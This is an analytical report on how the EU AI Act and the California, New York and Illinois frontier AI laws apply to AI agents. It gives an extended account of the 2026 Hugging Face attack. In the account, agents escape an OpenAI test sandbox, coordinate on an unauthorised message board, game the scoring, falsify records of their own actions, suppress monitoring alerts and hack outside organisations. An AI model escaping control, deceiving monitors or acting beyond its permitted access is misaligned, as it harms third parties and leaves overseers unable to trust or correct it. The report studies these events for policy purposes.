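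The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for it. According to Uuk, feedback is open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and send the results to the authority. They can refer to parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

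### Whether a person can oversee thousands of actions

The assistant could read and rank the 3,000 applications in an afternoon. A recruiter spending one minute on each would need 50 hours.

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a person to check every ranking. The employer could therefore let the agent rank freely while a person controls the steps that affect applicants. For example, the agent could hold every invitation and rejection until a recruiter releases it. The recruiter could also read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the scores, and compare results for men and women or for different age groups.

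Smith stresses that such limits must be enforced outside the model. An instruction not to send rejections is weak protection, because the model may have learned in training to get round oversight. It is safer to give the agent an email account that cannot send anything until a person approves the batch. An agent that only summarises emails should be able to read them but not send or delete them.

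This kind of oversight can catch a consistent error, such as a penalty for career gaps, but it will miss many individual mistakes. A recruiter may never read the CV of a good applicant whom the agent ranks 900th, and under time pressure may approve the batch with a glance. The European Commission's draft describes a similar problem, in which people formally review background checks but the system's risk scores still determine who advances.

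A person can oversee thousands of fast actions if the employer groups them and slows down the few that matter most. It is an open question whether this counts as "effective" oversight of decisions about individual people. An employer would have a stronger case that it does if recruiters read every application near the cut-off and a sample of the rest.

### When an agent writes to strangers

Article 50 already applies, having taken effect while the high-risk rules were on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). It covers the assistant even when the assistant only schedules meetings.

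Under Article 50(1), providers must design the system itself to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. It is not required where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, but an ordinary-looking email from a company address would rarely meet that test.

If the assistant writes to an applicant to arrange an interview, its first message should therefore state that it comes from an AI system. A notice on the employer's settings page would not reach the applicant. It is less clear whether this duty applies when a recruiter edits and sends an email that the assistant drafted, because the applicant is then arguably dealing with the recruiter.

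Article 50(1) makes the provider responsible for ensuring that people are told they are dealing with an AI system, but the deployer may control the agent's instructions. For example, a provider might build in a notice, and an employer might then tell the agent to sign as "Anna from HR". Article 50(1) does not directly forbid the employer to do that, though other laws on deception might. The provider can reduce the risk by adding the notice outside the text that the employer can edit.

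Article 50(2) separately requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A hidden mark does not replace the notice to the applicant, because the applicant would not see the mark. Deployers must label AI-written text only when it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so this duty does not cover a private email about an interview.

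### The delay and the case against it

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Those dates have moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. They argued that applying the rules without these would have raised costs too much.

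Companies had a real problem, because "appropriate" accuracy or "effective" oversight can mean many things, and a provider that guessed wrong could face a fine. But the EU's own institutions caused part of the delay. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy (2026), the Commission was due to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026. The draft came more than three months late.

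Waiting for the standards may also help less with agents than with other systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* found that working drafts from January 2026 only partly covered agents' cybersecurity, oversight, transparency and drift. And if the length of the tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, it will double more than four times during a 16-month delay.

The delay also widens a permanent exemption. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. A vendor could launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to new customers for years. The exemption also covers deployers, so employers using that version would not owe the Article 26 duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in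 any case.

How long an agent keeps this exemption depends on what counts as a significant design change. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, which can alter its behaviour far more than a change to the interface. If authorities treat replacing the model as a significant design change, most exempt agents will soon come under the rules. If they don't, vendors will have a reason to describe large changes as routine updates.

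The case for delay is much stronger for some duties than for others. A provider may need a standard to know how accurate a ranking system should be, but an employer does not need one to tell applicants that an agent is ranking them, keep the agent's logs for six months or put a trained person in charge. The EU could have kept the original date for those three duties and postponed the rest.

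## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to companies that train the largest AI models. An employer in one of these states that uses an agent to rank job applicants has no obligations under them. The laws resemble the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, but they require less testing and carry much smaller fines.

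California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as taking the same "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish their methods for managing severe risks and report incidents to state officials. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

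### Who SB 53 covers

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and other later training by the developer. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

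Because of the revenue test, most of SB 53's duties and all of its civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with almost no sales that used investors' money to fund an enormous training run would still have to publish a short transparency report and report incidents, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to do either.

California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though a company with low revenue is not necessarily behind the frontier. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

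SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
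- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The entry on cyberattacks and crimes is plainly about agents, but it covers only conduct without "meaningful" human supervision, which leaves out many attacks in which people use agents as tools. A criminal who chose the targets and approved each step would be supervising the agent, so the attack would probably fall outside this entry however much damage it did. The statute does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether glancing at the agent's log once an hour would count as supervision.

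### What developers must publish and send to the state

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds if so, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

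SB 53 sets no minimum standard for assessing or managing catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to describe "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A developer could therefore lawfully release a model in California without running a test that the EU's code of practice calls for, unless it had committed to that test in its framework.

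A large developer must follow the framework it writes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. This gives developers a reason to promise little. Instead of committing to test whether every new model can escape a closed test environment, a company can avoid most of the legal risk by promising "appropriate evaluations". A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

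Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

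Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. California requires more here than the EU's code, which requires a full report only when a model goes on the market. However, the duty covers only assessments the developer has made.

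SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as salespeople, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer cannot punish the covered employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who makes a report monthly updates.

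Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

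- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

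A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the Office.

Whether a developer must report an incident usually depends on the kind and amount of harm. If an agent that orders medicines for a hospital ignores a command to stop and even one patient is injured as a result, the model's developer must report it. If an agent at a bank escapes its user's control and destroys records worth $900 million, the developer need not report it, on the natural reading of the statute, because nobody was hurt and the loss is under $1 billion. The harm from an agent that wrongly rejected every job applicant over 50 would fall far short of the reporting threshold.

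Deception is the only ground for a report before anyone has suffered harm, but the model must deceive its own developer. An agent that hid its actions from the shop using it would not qualify. The developer must also judge whether the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and careful companies could disagree about that.

The exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, so a developer might have to report a model that deceived its monitors during an ordinary coding test. This matters in practice because the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also began in a test environment.

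Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must report a model that copies its own weights out of the company's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. In California, the developer must report this only if it leads to injury, death or catastrophic damage, or involves the kind of deception described above. SB 53's employment provisions use a slightly wider definition that also covers weight theft that damages property. That definition affects which employees the law protects but not what a developer must report.

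Agents make many small mistakes, such as selling goods below cost, and an emergency office that received thousands of reports about them could miss a real warning. This is a reasonable argument for reporting only severe events, but SB 53's thresholds also exclude serious near misses, such as an agent that breaks into another company's network and stops before it damages anything. Officials could learn the most from these near misses before a disaster.

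### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois use California's computing and revenue thresholds and its four kinds of critical safety incident. The states' laws differ mainly in timing, registration and checking.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
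| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the final text moved closer to California's law but kept some marked differences, most notably the 72-hour deadline.

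The start of the 72-hour period may matter as much as its length. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident. A company that investigated a suspicious event for three weeks could argue in California that it discovered the incident only at the end, but in New York it would probably have missed the deadline.

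From January, a large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of administering the law. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The statute does not require it to describe how the company's models behave, and gives officials no express power to refuse a company because its model is dangerous. The system is therefore closer to a register of companies than to a licence. A developer that fails to file can be liable for $1,000 a day.

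A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, although the office can share them with other government bodies. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report of anonymised information about incidents. It can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident, so New York could tighten its reporting system without another statute.

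Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology companies also lobbied hard in Illinois, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

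The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published and any other material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read documents on site without taking notes.

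The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, so neither automatically receives the full report.

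These audits address a weakness in California's law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An Illinois auditor could discover that a developer never ran the tests it claimed to have run.

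But the audit mostly checks whether a developer kept its own promises. The auditor does not have to test the model, and a developer with a weak framework could pass by following that framework. The audit also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so an auditor would not necessarily check whether the developer had reported every incident it should have.

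Lawyers disagree about how much trouble the differences cause. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine stresses that a common model is taking shape. For frontier developers, the common model seems the more accurate description, because one detailed framework could serve in all three states and a company could report every incident within 72 hours. The three laws also let a developer meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards that the state has accepted, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

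### The companies that build and use agents

In these statutes, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to someone else, so an employer that puts an agent to work is not deploying a model. The laws also usually don't cover a company that builds an agent on another firm's model, because to be covered it would have to use more than 10^26 operations in training a model itself.

In the example of an online shop whose agent issues refunds, the company that trained the underlying model must publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. The shop and the company that connected the model to a payment service have none of these duties, even though they decide how much the agent can spend and whether anyone checks its work.

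This division weakens incident reporting. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its user's control, so the legislatures did consider failures at a customer's business. But only the developer has to report them, and the customer will often find out first. The customer could use the public reporting channel, but has no duty to and may prefer to keep an embarrassing failure quiet. The frontier laws' whistleblower rules do not cover the customer's staff.

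It can also be hard to tell whether the model contributed to the harm. The laws exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. If an agent ordered a safe change to a power grid and a faulty control program carried out a different one, the model's developer would have a good case that the exclusion applied. Investigators would need the agent's logs to settle the question, but the deployer or the toolmaker may hold those logs, and none of the three laws requires these companies to keep them.

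*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not be expected to manage these risks alone. The argument is persuasive for the harms that agents are most likely to cause, such as mistaken payments or unfair rejections, because these depend heavily on what a deployer lets the agent do. It is less persuasive for a model that tends to deceive its monitors. A shop or a hospital has little chance of detecting that tendency and cannot retrain the model, so the developer has to deal with it.

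### SB 53's first year

Outsiders still have little evidence of how well SB 53 works, because incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly anonymised reports on incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until those appear, the public has no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

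The safety frameworks are easier to check because developers must publish them on their websites. But according to the statute's findings, the major developers were already doing so voluntarily before it passed, so the frameworks' existence is weak evidence that the law changed anything. The law did give the state the power to fine a large developer for breaking its framework. California has also sued OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

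In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. In the year after it passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

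They call the law a critical first step and list what California still needs, including a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. They also consider several basic questions open, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information. The authors know the system well, though some have ties to it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

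John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is also broadly favourable to these laws. Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let developers design their own frameworks and then hold them to what they wrote. But it does not justify the high thresholds for incident reports, because a state that wants evidence about a fast-changing technology has more reason to collect reports of near misses.

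Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. By August 2026, OpenAI, which the law regulates, was asking California to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The following month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

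## The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. In November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two older laws that do not mention AI.

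### The attack

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. Each was supposed to work separately in a sealed environment called a sandbox. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to test everything the models could do.

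A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. Some of the agents ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

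The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face.

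METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They could already produce the right flags by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but still took part.

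METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did but little help in judging whether OpenAI was careless, because OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were outside METR's remit.

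Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts. The company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's technical report later stated that the agents had also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

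### What OpenAI noticed before and after

Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company learned of the attack. Bonta alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that its own security tool flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. The two companies compared their evidence, and it matched. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

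On either account, OpenAI did not recognise the attack while it was happening. It had also had earlier signs that its agents could get round their restrictions, as its report describes:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
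| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. One team had seen something important while another was handling the alarm, and the test restarted before anyone connected the first team's observation to the alarm. A court would need little knowledge of AI to judge this part of the case.

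### Why the attack fell below SB 53's threshold

California's position is that OpenAI did not have to report the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state's AI safety law, SB 53, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. If the research model passed the law's computing threshold, it could have been involved in any of them, even though OpenAI never released it.

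**Access to or theft of model weights** counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack, so the attack would not qualify even if the agents had copied a model.

The agents' conduct fits the law's definition of catastrophic risk in two ways. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, and they evaded their developer's control. But the harm described in published accounts is far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the state cannot add separate incidents together to reach it.

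A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk "materialises" as soon as an uncontrolled attack begins, so even modest harm from it would count. That reading would make the law's high thresholds almost irrelevant to reporting, and a court would probably reject it.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of the agents, but SB 53 requires a report only if this causes death or bodily injury.

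**Deception of the developer** is the only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage, and the state's conclusion about it is open to dispute. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained false entries, which showed a different command from the one that had run.

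The law makes an exception for tests designed to produce deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the scoring software, not its staff. The distinction is narrow, because the software belonged to OpenAI and its staff would rely on the same records to find out what the agents had done.

OpenAI's better argument is that the false entries were all small in scale, as METR found, and so did not materially increase catastrophic risk. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, and wrote that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. On this evidence, officials could reasonably have decided that the attack was reportable. However, METR did not publish its findings until 26 August, well after OpenAI had disclosed the attack.

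A report to the state would have added little to what was publicly known about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI disclosed the connection within a day of discovering it. The high reporting threshold matters more for the incidents OpenAI did not announce.

### The complaint

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring to protect the public, and misled people about it. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

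Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions, but removed protections during testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Meanwhile, he alleges, OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state also contends that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework called for (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

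Bonta also argues that the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI allegedly told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The agents' other alleged targets include a foreign government's health databases and OpenAI's own internal systems. The total does not show how serious the incidents were, since opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a company might each count as one loss of control.

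In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Without this more recent evidence, OpenAI could argue that it had solved the problem over the summer.

The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". The state wanted details of every incident, but says it received only general descriptions of selected ones, along with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

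OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. The company said in a statement that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing such behaviour (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said it would continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General's office.

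The subpoena dispute may matter less now that the state has sued, because the parties to a civil case can demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath. Officials could use those powers to get the incident records that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to send them.

### What the state must prove about unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. The law protects consumers as well as competitors, and the state does not have to show that OpenAI harmed a competitor.

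A practice is **fraudulent** under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The Attorney General does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on what it said. The state would need to identify specific statements about testing and show that they were misleading.

This looks like the state's best option. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, the decision in June to let the test continue and the undetected attack in July are strong evidence against the company. OpenAI could answer that its statements described goals or were too general for anyone to rely on. It could also argue that customers buy ChatGPT for what it does and care little about how the company tests unreleased models. That argument is less convincing for a business that gives OpenAI confidential data, because agents also gained administrator access to some of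 OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

To show that a practice is **unlawful**, the state must prove that the practice violated another law. The state could cite SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It might also cite California's computer-crime statute, but that would be harder because the statute covers people who knowingly access computers, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have known that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

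The test for an **unfair** practice is less settled. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, while others ask whether it offends a policy in existing law. OpenAI can argue that testing dangerous abilities before release is very useful, and that a hacking test requires a model that won't refuse to hack. But a company can switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse and still monitor it. OpenAI states in its technical report that its product guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe, which helps the state argue that better monitoring was feasible.

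The state is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

- If each of 80 losses of control counts once, each defendant would owe $200,000.
- If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the state attributes to the attacking agents counts, each would owe $44 million.
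- If the court counts misled customers, a million of them would mean $2.5 billion.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and to restore money that people and organisations lost. This part of the case looks weaker. The Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages, and restitution under it generally means returning money that the defendant took in. Hugging Face's costs for investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems did not go to OpenAI. OpenAI also did not sell the research model that drove the attack, so the state would have to show that unsafe testing helped OpenAI profit in some other way.

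### What the state must prove about public nuisance

California's definition of a public nuisance dates from the 19th century. It covers anything that harms health, or interferes with the use of property or the comfort of life, for a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are a polluting factory or a blocked road. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI caused it or helped create it. It does not have to prove that everyone suffered equally.

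Courts have applied public nuisance law to modern industries before. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies over lead paint because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use inside homes, knowing it was hazardous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

But lead paint was already on the walls of many thousands of homes, while the confirmed victims of OpenAI's agents are a much smaller group of organisations. Much of the state's case concerns possible future harm. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) mentions the state's fear that agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. A court can act against a threatened nuisance, but it will want evidence that the harm is likely.

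The state's one argument based on present burdens is Bonta's contention that people and businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. One such burden is replacing access tokens, as Hugging Face advised its users to do, but this is a small inconvenience compared with living next to a polluting factory.

If the state wins, the court can order OpenAI to end, or "abate", the nuisance, for example by using stronger sandboxes or monitoring every test live. OpenAI will presumably reply that there is nothing left to abate. It stopped training and running the research model on 25 July and has since tightened its test environments. It also paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, although the pause ended on 1 October. The state's answer will depend on how many of the 80 incidents happened after the July repairs, and how serious they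 were.

In a lawsuit filed in June, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs also accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, based on harm to people who used ChatGPT. California has the harder task of applying nuisance law to experiments that the public never took part in and mostly did not know about.

### How far the lawsuit could reach

If Bonta succeeds, companies testing agents in California would in effect have to contain them, monitor them while they run, and be truthful with the public about both. No California AI statute clearly imposes these duties. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a sandbox. The EU's AI Act largely excludes work on a model before release, while the general laws have no such exclusion.

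They also have no threshold for computing power, revenue or deaths. Suppose a start-up builds a shopping agent on another company's model and tests it on live websites, while telling customers that a person watches every run. If nobody is watching and the agent places orders with real shops, the start-up could face an unfair competition claim, even though SB 53 would not apply to it. An employer that made the same false promise about its own agent could be in the same position.

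The main weakness of this approach is that companies cannot tell in advance what it requires. The state may persuade a judge that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate without establishing what adequate monitoring is. Industry practice offers little guidance. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A court could treat this as the normal standard of care or as evidence that the whole industry is careless.

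The lawsuit might also have limited effect on anyone other than OpenAI. A decision by a California trial court does not bind other courts, and a settlement would bind only OpenAI. Other developers would still take notice, but a rule that applied to all of them would have to come from an appeals court or the legislature.

OpenAI may argue that the legislature already set the rules for severe AI risks in SB 53, and that a judge should not add stricter ones. California courts reject unfair competition claims over conduct that another statute clearly permits. But this defence looks weak, because SB 53 only leaves the Hugging Face attack out of its list of reportable incidents and does not permit a company to let its agents attack others. The defence is stronger against any demand that OpenAI regularly report incidents below the SB 53 threshold.

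The lawsuit could also make companies less open. Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own reports, so another developer might decide it is safer to publish less and keep outside investigators away. The claim about misleading statements adds to this risk, since a company that promises nothing about its tests is harder to accuse of deception. Mandatory reporting would reduce the advantage of staying silent, because careful companies and secretive ones would have to disclose the same kinds of incidents.

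### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI has some basis for saying that its rivals have the same problem. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists several cases besides Anthropic's three break-ins. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a cybersecurity test, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. The security start-up Irregular was running the tests in both cases. Australia's government said in September that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a Medicare statistics website in June but had not reached personal information.

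OpenAI's agents also reached US government websites, according to ABC News. The company found that they had used several of the sites in unexpected ways but saw no sign that they had compromised any. On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

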